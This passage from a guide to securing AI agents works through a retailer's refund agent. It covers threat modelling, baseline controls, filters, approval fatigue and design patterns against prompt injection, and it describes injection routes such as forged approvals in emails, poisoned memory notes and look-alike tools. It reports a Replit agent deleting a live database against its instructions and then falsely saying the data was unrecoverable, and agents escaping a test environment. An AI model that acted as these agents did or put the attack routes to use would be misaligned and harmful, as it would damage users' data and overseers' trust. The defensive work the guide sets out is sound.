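OWASP's longer guide is better for that. It sorts 17 threats using six questions: whether the agent decides its own steps, relies on stored memory, acts through tools, depends on authentication, needs human involvement, and works with other agents. The retailer would answer no to the last question, so it could set aside the threats that apply only to groups of agents. It could also borrow from the guide's worked threat model for an agent that processes employees' expense claims, a task similar to handling refunds. The guide deliberately leaves out threats that are not specific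 to agents, so a team that used nothing else would overlook an ordinary flaw in the payments software.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. It is most useful for working out how an attacker would get from one step to the next, and testers can take attack ideas from it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend ATLAS and OWASP's material for threat modelling. They warn that ATLAS, like OWASP's older list for language models, concentrates on weaknesses in the models, so both may not fully capture attacks that are unique to agents.

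MAESTRO, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. The team looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. At the retailer, for example, a poisoned note in the data layer could cause a bad payment that the monitoring layer records as normal. *AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that STRIDE often misses such combinations. Its first author, Ken Huang, devised MAESTRO, so he is partly arguing for his own method. OWASP recommends that practitioners take note of MAESTRO's additions for agents, but chose not to base its guide on any one method, partly because methods can put newcomers off. Seven layers are a lot for a shop with one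 agent and four tools, and the retailer can't inspect its supplier's model anyway. A bank with dozens of connected agents would benefit more from them.

All of these aids start from an attacker or a weak component. The six agencies also recommend STPA-Sec, the security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis, because harm in agent systems often comes from how components interact. Analysts begin with the losses they want to avoid, then diagram who or what controls each action, including people. They then ask how each action could cause a loss if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, stopped too soon or continued too long.

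Suppose an agent takes the action "pay refund" and the payments system pays the customer, but its confirmation gets lost on the way back. The agent tries again, and the customer receives the money twice. There was no attacker and both programs worked as designed, so a search for faulty components would find nothing. IMDA gives a similar example, in which one agent offers refunds to close complaints quickly while a second agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The company would then promise some customers refunds that it does not pay. STPA-Sec is good at finding such cases, but it requires the team to understand the whole business process. It also has no catalogue of attack techniques, so it works best alongside OWASP's lists.

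### Ranking the threats and assigning controls

The threat model then feeds into the risk assessment. IMDA's risk factors include the scope of an agent's actions and its autonomy. They also include access to sensitive data and actions that are hard to reverse, which make a failure more severe, and complicated tasks and exposure to outside systems, which make a failure more likely. Anyone can email the refund agent, so injected instructions score high on likelihood. A leaked address is harder to reverse than a wrong refund, because the retailer may be able to recover the money but can't make the address private again.

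Estimating the yearly cost of each threat helps to compare them, up to a point. Suppose the agent pays 500 refunds a day, averaging £40, and one confirmation in 500 gets lost. The retailer then pays one customer twice each day, which costs £14,600 a year. A leak that would cost £1 million and has a 6% chance of happening each year has an expected cost of £60,000 a year. But the retailer can count lost confirmations in its payment records, whereas the 6% is a guess. If the chance were 1%, the leak's expected cost would be £10,000, less than that of the duplicate refunds. Rankings of attacks therefore deserve less confidence than rankings of malfunctions.

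The same threat can also rank differently in different systems. Aviv and colleagues considered five ways of deploying the payments protocol and scored each of their 48 threats separately for every deployment it applied to. Eight threats were high risk in at least one deployment. The retailer should therefore be wary of copying severity ratings from somebody else's threat model.

Organisations can use a risk ranking to decide how much freedom an agent gets. In one of IMDA's case studies, the automation company Dayos scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets. It needs an engineer's approval for another 30% and does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

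Finally, the team gives each threat a control and a pass-or-fail test. Applying this process to the refund agent produces the six threats below, with the most urgent first.

| Threat | Route | Effect | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of customer data | An email tells the agent to look up other people's orders and include them in its reply | Strangers receive names and addresses, which the retailer cannot recall | The lookup tool returns only the verified sender's orders, and replies go only to the address on file | Plant invented customers in a test database and check that their details never leave it |
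| Refund that breaks the policy | An email claims that a manager has already approved the refund | A customer keeps both the goods and the money | Ordinary software checks the order's owner, date and status, with limits of £100 per refund and £10,000 a day | Send false approvals and confirm that the payments tool refuses them |
| Poisoned note | An email makes the agent record a standing approval, which it reads weeks later | Bad refunds that nobody connects with the original email | The payment check ignores notes, and notes have fixed fields | Plant a note, start a new conversation and request a refund |
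| Double payment | A confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again | The retailer pays twice without any attack | The payments system accepts each refund reference only once | Block the confirmation in a sandbox and count the payments |
| Malicious tool | An engineer connects a look-alike tool from an outside supplier | The tool copies customer data or feeds instructions to the agent | The agent can connect only to approved tools in fixed versions | Try to connect an unapproved tool in a sandbox |
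| Overloaded supervisors | An attacker sends thousands of borderline claims that need approval | Tired supervisors approve fraudulent refunds | Claims above a daily number wait, and none goes through by default | Mix known bad claims into a busy day and count the approvals |

The last threat arises only if the retailer decides to send larger refunds to a supervisor for approval, since the original agent pays refunds without asking anyone. OWASP's expense-claims example includes this kind of attack, in which injected text produces thousands of low-priority approval requests until reviewers approve the harmful ones without looking. Controls can create new threats, so the team has to go through the diagram again after choosing controls.

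Some risk remains in every row, even with the controls applied. With both refund limits, an attacker could still take up to £10,000 a day until somebody noticed. A named manager should either accept that risk or lower the limit. IMDA also advises updating the threat model regularly, because a new tool or data source adds arrows to the diagram.

### How well threat models find real flaws

Researchers rarely know every flaw in a real system, so they struggle to say what share of them a threat model includes. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using two deliberately insecure applications: a cloud application with 7 known flaws and a banking application with 63, including 10 in its AI customer support.

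The researchers gave two tools the diagrams and descriptions of each application, but not the lists of its flaws. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool derives threats from a fixed library based on STRIDE. ThreMoLIA, which the researchers developed, uses a language model (GPT-5 in this study) to derive threats from STRIDE, ATLAS, several OWASP lists and other frameworks. An expert counted a flaw as found if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

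| Tool | Cloud application | Bank | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 | 39 of 70 (56%) |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 | 53 of 70 (76%) |
| ThreMoLIA, best result | 7 of 7 | 58 of 63 | 65 of 70 (93%) |

Adamov and colleagues emphasise the best result, but for the bank that result combines two configurations that received extra documentation. The diagram-only result is the fairer comparison, and it still favours the language model. Microsoft's tool missed all 10 flaws in the AI customer support, while ThreMoLIA's best configurations found all 10. This difference may be due as much to the lists of AI threats that only ThreMoLIA had as to the language model. Either way, a retailer that relied on a STRIDE-only tool would probably miss the flaws that matter most in its agent.

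A serious weakness of the scoring is that it gave credit for every flaw found but took nothing off for irrelevant threats, so a tool could improve its score by producing a longer list. Both applications are also public, and GPT-5 may have seen them in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk. The evidence about AI flaws comes from only 10 examples in one application. However, GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

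Irrelevant threats are a real problem when people do the threat modelling. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compared student teams using two versions of the method. Teams averaged 5.3 correct and 11.3 incorrect threats with one version, and 5.9 and 9.5 with the other. In the original experiment, teams found about twice as many correct threats, but at least half of their entries were still wrong. The students did worst on repudiation and elevation of privilege, which is worrying for agents because injected instructions belong mainly under elevation of privilege. The automotive team had no incorrect threats, which suggests that experience helps, but this was a single team and the researchers were deliberately cautious about rejecting its entries.

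Language models have made mistakes with STRIDE too. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models on sorting threats to 5G phone networks into the six categories, and the best accuracy was 72%. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on a similar task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough for the researchers to consider the results reliable. Sorting threats is a different skill from finding them, though, and a team that puts an attack in the wrong category can still choose the right control.

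Aviv and colleagues tested their predictions on a working testbed that they built because no complete public deployment of the payments protocol was available. Their five demonstration attacks covered all eight threats they had rated high-risk, which shows that those threats were more than theoretical. The tests do not measure how many threats they missed, and attacks succeed more easily on a system that the attackers built themselves.

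None of these studies followed companies over time to see whether those that modelled threats had fewer incidents. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), practitioners in earlier research agreed that threat analysis makes products more secure, but that is only their opinion. There is little evidence for threat modelling of agents, and the case for it rests mostly on the reasonable idea that a team cannot block a route it has never noticed. The studies do support one easy precaution, which is to combine several lists of threats. In the bank experiment, two of ThreMoLIA's configurations together found 58 flaws, while neither found more than 54 alone. The retailer could have a language model produce several lists and ask someone who knows the refund process to remove the nonsense.

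### When nobody can list everything an agent might do

A sceptic could object that threat modelling is futile for an agent. Conventional software has a limited number of paths through its code, whereas a language model can write any text and call its tools in any order. The six agencies' warning about unpredictable behaviour supports this objection. On this view, a list of threats will always be incomplete, and a neat table may give managers false confidence.

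The list will be incomplete, but the retailer can limit the agent's effects without predicting its behaviour. The agent affects the outside world only through its tools, so the £10,000 daily cap on refunds holds even if the agent does something nobody has thought of. The cap depends on the payments system, which engineers can inspect and test, and requires no assumption about the language model. IMDA recommends setting such limits at the planning stage. In Huang and colleagues' design, every outside action passes through a single gateway, which gives the team one place to enforce the limits.

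How well this works depends on the kind of harm. Financial losses are the easiest to limit because software can block payments once they reach a set total. Data disclosure is harder to limit because one email can reveal a great deal, but a lookup tool that returns only the sender's own orders keeps other customers' records out of the reply. False statements are harder still, and no permission setting could have stopped Who Gives A Crap's agent from confirming the wrong price, because the agent was allowed to write to customers.

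The limits on an agent also have to work. In the July incident behind California's lawsuit, OpenAI's agents broke out of the test environment meant to contain them. The retailer's agent has no tool for running code, so it has far fewer ways to attempt anything similar, but its limits still need testing like any other software.

This approach achieves little for agents with very broad permissions. IMDA describes computer-use agents, which operate a screen, mouse and keyboard and can do anything a person could do with that computer and browser. If the retailer gave such an agent a supervisor's login, it could confidently say only that the agent could do whatever the supervisor could. To set a useful limit on the damage, the retailer would have to replace the login with a few narrow tools.

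## Baseline guardrails that every agent should have

A threat model produces controls for one agent, whereas a baseline sets the minimum for every agent in the organisation. The refund agent's £100 limit suits a shop where most refunds are small, but it would be useless for an agent that buys aircraft parts. The baseline rule behind it might be that any agent able to spend money has a spending limit that the language model cannot change. The security team writes that rule once, and each product team sets the amount based on its own threat model.

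Monitoring software uses the word "baseline" differently. A "behavioural baseline" is a record of what an agent normally does, which the software compares with what the agent is doing now. This comparison would not reveal a data leak that began on the agent's first day, because the leak would be part of the record.

### What the published baselines contain

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partners give the most detailed advice on agents, organised by stage into design, development, deployment and operation. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces any agent, including strong authentication and passwords or keys that expire when a job is done. The measures range from basic logging to cryptographic proof that an agent is running unmodified code, which would be difficult for a small business. The agencies do not mark which measures every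 agent needs, so a security team has to choose its own minimum.

European standards cover more kinds of AI in less detail. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), for example, applies to AI in general. The specification that preceded it has 13 principles, divided into 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The principles follow a system from secure design to the end of its life, a stage that is easy to forget even though an agent's old keys and customer notes may remain. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* mentions principles on evaluating threats, tracking assets and enabling human responsibility. Those apply as much to a chatbot as to an agent that pays refunds, so the retailer would have to work out what they mean for its payments tool.

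The guidance from CSA Singapore and IMDA is closer to a list of optional controls than a set of minimum requirements. CSA says it released its addendum on securing agents, dated 17 June 2026, for public consultation. The addendum supplements general guidelines from 2024, whose companion guide offers controls that system owners "may consider". IMDA recommends the addendum as a fuller list than its own sample controls, which include strict input formats for tools and no write access to sensitive databases unless the agent strictly needs it.

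OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks, which are points in an agent's run where outside software can inspect a step and block it, so that one set of policies can work across agents from different suppliers. The ACS project also specifies how to trace an agent's actions and list its components. Pillar Security, a vendor that contributes to the project, explains in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* that adopters can start with a small mandatory core and add optional layers. The retailer can use a hook to enforce a refund limit, but still has to decide what the limit should be.

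The US has not yet published a baseline of this kind for agents. In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a project to develop overlays, each of which adapts its general catalogue of security controls to one type of system. It proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. The project page is called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because NIST now has to use "super intelligence" where it used to write "AI". As of the page's latest update, on 20 October 2026, NIST had published neither overlay, and its only draft outline was for predictive AI.

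A security team therefore has to assemble its own baseline. Ten controls recur in the advice on agents, and each fails in a different way.

### Identity, credentials and tools

Each agent should have its own identity, a cryptographic key that other systems recognise. The six agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing any key that is not on it. If the refund agent shared a key with a stock-ordering agent, nobody could tell from the payments log which of them had paid a refund, and the retailer could not lock one out without locking out the other. A separate identity does not stop prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still presents a valid key. It can even hide the damage, as in one of the agencies' scenarios, where an attacker approves payments through a procurement agent and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests.

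Scoped, expiring credentials limit what their holder can do and for how long. When a customer writes about an order, ordinary software could give the refund agent a token that can refund only that order and expires after ten minutes, so a thief would gain little by stealing it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, describes a payroll version in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and caps the total bank transfer.

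This control fails if a system checks permission once and reuses the result. In the agencies' support-agent scenario, the attacker benefits from approvals that the system granted at start-up. The control also fails if the model determines what the token covers. A hijacked refund agent would request a token for somebody else's order, so the software that issues tokens must look up the sender's orders itself.

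A tool allow-list restricts the agent to approved versions of approved tools. It blocks the look-alike tool from the threat model, but it doesn't control how the agent uses an approved tool. The refund tool has to be on the list, and it is the one most attackers want. Some tools also load new code while they run, so the version that handles customers' data may differ from the one an engineer approved.

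### Policy checks and containment

A policy check outside the model is ordinary software that decides whether each tool call can go ahead. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, a separate project that happens to share OWASP's initials, is one design for it. Microsoft argues that companies otherwise scatter their security rules across prompts, application code and filters. Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* sets out the sequence:

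1. The program that runs the agent pauses at a defined point, such as before a payment.
2. It sends the policy engine a complete snapshot of the relevant facts.
3. The engine applies the policy and returns a verdict, which is always the same for the same facts.
4. The program enforces the verdict. If the check itself fails, the action does not go ahead.

For a refund, the snapshot would include the order's owner, the delivery date, the amount and the day's total so far. The engine stores nothing between checks, so it can apply the £10,000 daily cap only if the program supplies an accurate total. Suppose the total is £9,920 and two £80 refunds arrive at the same moment. Each check calculates a new total of exactly £10,000, so both pass and the retailer pays out £10,080. The payments system can prevent this by reserving the money before the check finishes. It would be worse if an engineer overlooked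 a second route to the payments tool that bypasses the check.

Sandboxes limit what an agent's code can access, and network limits restrict the addresses it can reach. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a web browser, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to open arbitrary web addresses, and the testers suggested a list of permitted sites as one remedy. Such lists fail when a permitted site can pass data on. EchoLeak sent stolen data out through a Microsoft Teams address that the victim's program already trusted. Network limits also can't stop the refund agent from sending data out by email, because its job is to send emails, so the retailer has to restrict the recipients instead.

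Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act, which limits the damage from both runaway loops and attacks. However, an attacker can act slowly enough to stay below them, or use up the limit to block refunds to honest customers. For example, 100 fraudulent refunds of £100 would exhaust the retailer's daily cap, and honest customers would have to wait until the next day.

Logging lets the retailer find out what happened. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to their logs, and that any request to delete logs require human approval. In one of their scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Even a complete log doesn't prevent incidents, and logs of long reasoning chains can become too bulky to search. IMDA also cautions that a model's written reasoning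 may not accurately explain why it acted, so the payments system's record of amounts and order numbers is better evidence than the agent's explanation.

A stop switch takes the agent offline. It works best when it cancels the agent's credentials at the payments system, because killing the agent's main program might leave a helper process running. If an attacker is taking £100 a minute, stopping the agent after half an hour limits the loss to £3,000, whereas the daily cap alone would allow £10,000. But somebody has to be available at any hour to notice the attack, and have the authority to press the switch. They also need another way to handle refunds, because a manager without one will hesitate to stop the agent. IMDA warns that staff can lose the skill to do a job by hand once agents take it over.

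### Fixed rules and model-based filters

An input filter screens text before the agent reads it, and an output filter screens a reply or tool call before it takes effect. Either can apply a fixed rule, such as blocking any reply that contains a postal address other than the customer's own, and can also use a second language model to judge whether the text looks dangerous.

IMDA prefers fixed rules, especially for risky actions. It reasons that removing a tool is more reliable than instructing an agent not to use it, since an agent can lose track of an instruction or be manipulated into ignoring it. Fixed rules are also much easier to test. An engineer can check a £100 refund limit by trying £100 and £100.01, and know that the result will be the same next week. A persuasive email can't change the rule, but a model-based filter has to process the attacker's text and can be manipulated by it,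 just as the agent can.

Fixed rules can't reliably catch harm that depends on what a text means. No list of banned phrases includes every way to insult a customer or to promise a refund that the policy forbids. Software could compare each price in a reply with the price list, but a reply that confirms a customer's mistaken belief about a price might contain no number. Only a person or another model can judge that kind of reply, and the retailer can't have a person read every reply.

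The Singapore company Cyber Sierra used both fixed rules and a second model as guardrails for an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The agent had been giving wrong answers because it consulted expired documents, so the developers attached version and expiry data to each document and used ordinary software to select only current ones. Fixed rules could not determine whether an answer followed from the evidence, so the developers used a second model to judge this, along with numerical measures of similarity and relevance. If an answer failed three times, the system stopped retrying.

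A sensible approach is for the retailer to first write fixed rules for every risk it can, then use model-based filters for the rest. The fixed rules still need to be well designed, because a £100 refund limit would allow a £90 refund to a customer who never returned the goods.

### What a second filter adds

The agencies recommend several overlapping layers of controls, so that no single failure is fatal. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If filter A and filter B each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is:

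P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If the filters fail independently, the second factor is still 10%, and 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attacks get through, or 10 out of 1,000. If B misses half of what A misses, 5% get through, or 50 out of 1,000. If B misses everything that A misses, the second factor is 100% and 10% get through, or 100 out of 1,000, the same as if the retailer had only the first filter.

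Vendors' error rates for each filter alone don't show whether two filters will miss the same attacks. Filters built on the same model, or trained on the same published attacks, will probably share blind spots. Attackers can also keep rewording an email until it passes both. A payment check based on the delivery date is a better second layer than another email filter, because rewording the email doesn't change the date.

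Filters also raise false alarms. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails, the refund agent's 2,000 emails a day produce about 20 false alarms. If one of the day's emails is an attack and the filter has a 90% chance of catching it, a supervisor who opens an alarm has about a 4% chance of finding the attack (0.9 out of 20.9). If an attack comes only once a month, the supervisor will check about 600 harmless emails for each attack.

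Checking 20 alarms a day at three minutes each takes an hour, which the retailer can probably spare. But a supervisor who has cleared 600 harmless emails in a row may stop reading them properly. Adding a second filter with the same false-alarm rate could raise the daily total to 40, which in the worst case would double the supervisor's work without catching any more attacks.

### Approval fatigue

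Human approval has the same weakness. A supervisor who spent two minutes on each of 250 refunds a day would need more than eight hours, and would be approving from habit long before the end. IMDA suggests watching for low rejection rates and short response times as signs of rubber-stamping. Neither is conclusive, since a low rejection rate might mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Planting known bad claims, as in the refund agent's threat model, is a more direct test.

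The Chinese technology company Tencent tries to reserve approvals for actions that matter. Its coding agent, CodeBuddy, has these defaults:

| Action | Default |
|---|---|
| Read a file | No approval |
| Edit a file | Approval, which lasts for the session |
| Run a command on the computer | Approval, which is permanent for that project or command |
| Fetch something from the internet | Approval |
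| Use an MCP tool | Allow, ask or deny, depending on the rules, plus a trust check when a server first connects |

The permanent approvals in Tencent's CodeBuddy are risky because a command can do far more harm than an edit to one file, yet permission to run a command doesn't expire and permission to edit does. To reduce this risk, CodeBuddy monitors for suspicious commands and can ask for fresh approval. For example, a developer might approve a command that downloads documentation, and a later version might include a second instruction that writes an unexpected file. This helps only if the monitor notices the change, so the approval system depends on a filter even though it was meant to catch what filters miss.

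CodeBuddy also explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. These explanations are useful to a tired engineer when they are accurate, but they may be wrong if an injected instruction has taken over the agent that writes them.

Removing the need for some approvals also reduces fatigue. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, lets developers run coding agents in sandboxes built into the operating system, where the agents can execute some commands without asking. Similarly, the retailer could automatically pay small refunds that pass the policy check and send only the exceptions to a supervisor. The agencies add that the designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. An agent that makes this decision itself can be persuaded not to ask for approval.

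### Scaling controls to the risk

Dayos, the automation company discussed under threat modelling, sorts IT requests into three tiers and varies its checks by tier. For the 60% of requests that its agent handles alone, the requester confirms the result and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For the 30% that need an engineer's approval, the agent first looks through logs and proposes a fix. Engineers handle the other 10%.

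Dayos considers the first tier safe because every action in it is reversible, but that is doubtful for password resets. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can change it back, but nobody can undo what the impostor read in the meantime. Asking the requester to confirm doesn't help if the requester is the attacker. Dayos would need to check the requester's identity before the reset, because an audit days later would be too late to prevent the harm.

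The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency, taking into account what an agent can do, which data it uses and how closely humans oversee it. Lower-level agents go through a quick review, mid-level agents need an impact assessment, and higher-level agents go to the company's system architects and, where appropriate, for testing. MSD does not consider monitoring sufficient for the highest levels, so it is building a policy check into the gateway that agents' requests pass through. It plans to have the check in place before it enables agents at those levels. By default, agents built into other companies' software can't act outside that software.

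Dayos applies its scale to tasks, and MSD applies its own to agents. Tiers for tasks suit the refund agent better, because it handles both a £5 refund for a broken mug and a demand for somebody's order history. IMDA published these accounts, but they are the companies' own, and none of the three companies (Dayos, MSD and Tencent) gives figures for mistakes or incidents. The accounts are evidence that large organisations can run such schemes, but not that the schemes prevent harm.

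### The Replit database deletion

A baseline should also work when nobody is attacking. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

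| Control | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|
| Separate identity | No, it would only have shown which agent was responsible |
| Scoped, expiring credentials | Yes, if they had covered only a test database |
| Tool allow-list | Only if it had excluded tools that can delete data |
| Policy check outside the model | Yes, with a rule against deleting live data |
| Sandbox and network limits | Yes, if the live database had been out of reach |
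| Input and output filters | An injection filter would not, because there was no injection; a filter on commands might have |
| Human approval | Yes, if the database had refused to act without it |
| Logging | No, but it would have helped Lemkin to establish what happened |
| Rate limits | Probably not, since one command can empty a database |
| Stop switch | Only if someone had pressed it before the command ran |

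Although the right controls are easy to pick in hindsight, the ones that would have worked here all limit what the agent can do, regardless of why it does it. Lemkin's instruction not to change anything existed only as text for the model to read, and IMDA advises against relying on that kind of safeguard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

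A rollback saved the data, but rollback is not among the ten controls. The agencies recommend ways to reverse an agent's actions, and a baseline should include backups that the agent cannot delete. For the refund agent, a backup would restore a damaged order database but could not unsend an email.

### Does one floor suit every agent?

Some engineers will object that a uniform baseline is too strict for some agents and too lax for others. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that tells staff which meeting rooms are free, and that it can only read one calendar. Requiring human approval and a sandbox for this agent would waste money and teach product teams to treat security as paperwork. The owner of the refund agent, on the other hand, could meet all ten requirements and stop worrying, even though the agent might still send a customer's address to a stranger.

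The complaint about burden is justified for long lists but weaker for a short one, because a key, a log entry and a stop switch add little work per agent once the organisation has built them centrally. Harmless agents also don't always stay harmless. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation reviewed the agent's permissions only when it first deployed it, and other agents later came to trust its output. If someone gives the meeting-room agent access to email next year, the retailer will need to know that the agent exists and who owns it.

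A baseline can avoid most of the waste by making the expensive controls conditional on what an agent can do:

| If the agent... | It must have... |
|---|---|
| Exists at all | Its own identity, expiring credentials, a tool allow-list, logs, a rate limit and a stop switch |
| Reads text that outsiders can write | Input and output filters, and no access to data unrelated to the request |
| Can change data, spend money or send messages | A policy check outside the model, hard limits, backups, and human approval for exceptions |
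| Can run code or browse the web | A sandbox and a list of permitted network addresses |

The same rules apply to every agent, but the meeting-room agent has to meet only the first row, while the refund agent has to meet the first three. If the meeting-room agent gains an email tool, it immediately has to meet the second and third rows too, and nobody has to debate again whether it is dangerous.

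False confidence is harder to prevent. A company whose agent obeys any email can still pass a card-industry penetration test, and it could pass an internal baseline review too. The retailer can reduce this danger by requiring the baseline before a risk review starts, rather than letting it replace the review. The manager who accepts the residual risk should then have to sign a specific statement, such as "this agent can lose up to £10,000 a day", instead of a form that lists ten controls as present.

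## Secure-by-design templates for product teams

The baseline requires the refund agent to have a payment check outside the model, but its engineers still have to design and build one. A secure-by-design template would save them most of that work. It is a reusable architecture, configuration or code base that product teams can adopt or adapt, with the baseline controls already built in.

A checklist is weaker than a template because it relies on each team to carry out every item correctly. If a hurried engineer working from a checklist forgets about logging, the agent goes live without logs unless a reviewer notices. An agent built from a template would still have logs, because the template includes logging unless the engineer removes it.

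### What a template contains

A template for agents that answer emails from the public might have these parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Reference architecture | Working code in which the model that reads emails cannot call the payments tool |
| Default permissions | Read access to the sender's own orders and nothing else |
| Approved tool gateway | A single service that holds the access keys and checks every tool call |
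| Logging | A record that links each tool call to the email that led to it |
| Test suite | The tests from the threat model, which run automatically after every change |
| Change rule | A list of what the product team may alter without a security review |

The gateway enforces most of the policy. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes gateways as the points where policy applies before an agent gets access to anything. It also recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's context. If the payments key never enters the refund agent's context, no email can make the model reveal it.

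Default permissions should match the agent's task. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new legal commitment that nobody asked it to make. A template could let such an agent pay approved invoices by default and refer every new commitment to a person for approval.

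For the change rule, IMDA suggests sorting changes by risk. Prompt refinements can get a light review, a new model or more autonomy may need a full one, and changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment. The retailer might let its product team freely reword replies or lower the £100 refund limit, but require a review before anyone raises the limit or adds a tool. Treating prompt changes as minor is reasonable only if the agent's safety doesn't depend on the prompt, which is another reason to put the controls in the gateway.

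### Evidence from ordinary software

Building security into shared components is a much older idea than AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list Secure by Design among the proven principles that organisations should apply to AI. The best evidence for this approach comes from Google. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an article about the company's experience, argues that common flaws persist because developers have to avoid the same mistake hundreds or thousands of times. Even experts slip occasionally, so Google changed its tools to make such mistakes difficult or impossible.

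Google prevents SQL injection in this way. Its internal database functions accept a query only as a special type of value, which developers can build only from text in the program itself or from trusted configuration files. If a developer tries to insert a customer's words into a query, the program does not compile. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, SQL injection is now "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code.

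Google did the same for cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser as if it belonged to the website. A decade before the article, Google typically found tens of XSS flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. It later found a number in the low single digits each year across all the applications built on its secure frameworks. Google's *Secure by Design* reports that hundreds of applications that fully adopted those frameworks together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years.

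A safer default can also replace a whole programming language. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares code in C and C++, where programmers have to manage memory correctly themselves, with code in Rust, which checks most of this automatically. Android had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of C and C++. Its engineers had found one potential flaw in roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million, and fixed it before release.

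All these figures come from Google, which did not assign teams to the new tools at random. Bug reports also undercount flaws, and the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But these problems are unlikely to explain differences this large, especially since the tools reject the dangerous code before it can run.

The evidence only partly supports templates for agents. Google could eliminate SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model can't do this, so no template can guarantee that an email contains no instructions. A template can still arrange the software around the model so that a hijacked model has little power.

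Google's other idea applies more directly to agents. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* observes that most applications belong to a few archetypes, such as a website with a database behind it, and that applications of the same archetype face many of the same threats. Agents have archetypes too, as one of IMDA's case studies illustrates. The blockchain company Stability Solutions runs 26 internal agents with access to as much company information as possible, but it gave its first agent for outsiders only a specially selected set of data and had employees vet incoming messages. The retailer would likewise need different templates for an agent that reads strangers' emails and one that reads only the staff calendar.

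### Six patterns for containing a hijacked model

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six architectures that a template can include. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | Mechanism | What an injection can still do |
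|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Make it pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
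| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | Put false information into the second model's answer |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which calls tools and uses isolated models to read text | Put false information into the program's data |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, before the deletion |

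The dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses ordinary software to label information so that a model with tools can use it without reading it. If the model that reads the content finds an email address, the software stores the address under a name such as "VAR". The model with tools can then output an instruction to send a message to VAR, and the software fills in the address just before sending.

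Terminal 3, the data-privacy company in IMDA's framework, uses a similar method to protect personal data. Its payroll agent receives only reference codes for employees. Salaries and bank details stay inside a secure hardware environment, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can't make it reveal them.

These guarantees cover only particular routes of attack. In plan-then-execute, an attacker can't add a step to the plan, but can still make a planned email say something false. The patterns also assume that the listed actions are safe. If "refund any order in full" is on the action-selector's list, restricting the agent to that list offers little protection.

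How much usefulness an agent loses depends on the task. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little from plan-then-execute, because messages from strangers should rarely determine which steps it takes. But they think an assistant that searches a computer for files would lose most of its flexibility if it had to choose from fixed commands. These are judgements about invented cases, so a product team needs to measure the loss on its own work.

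### CaMeL and its successors

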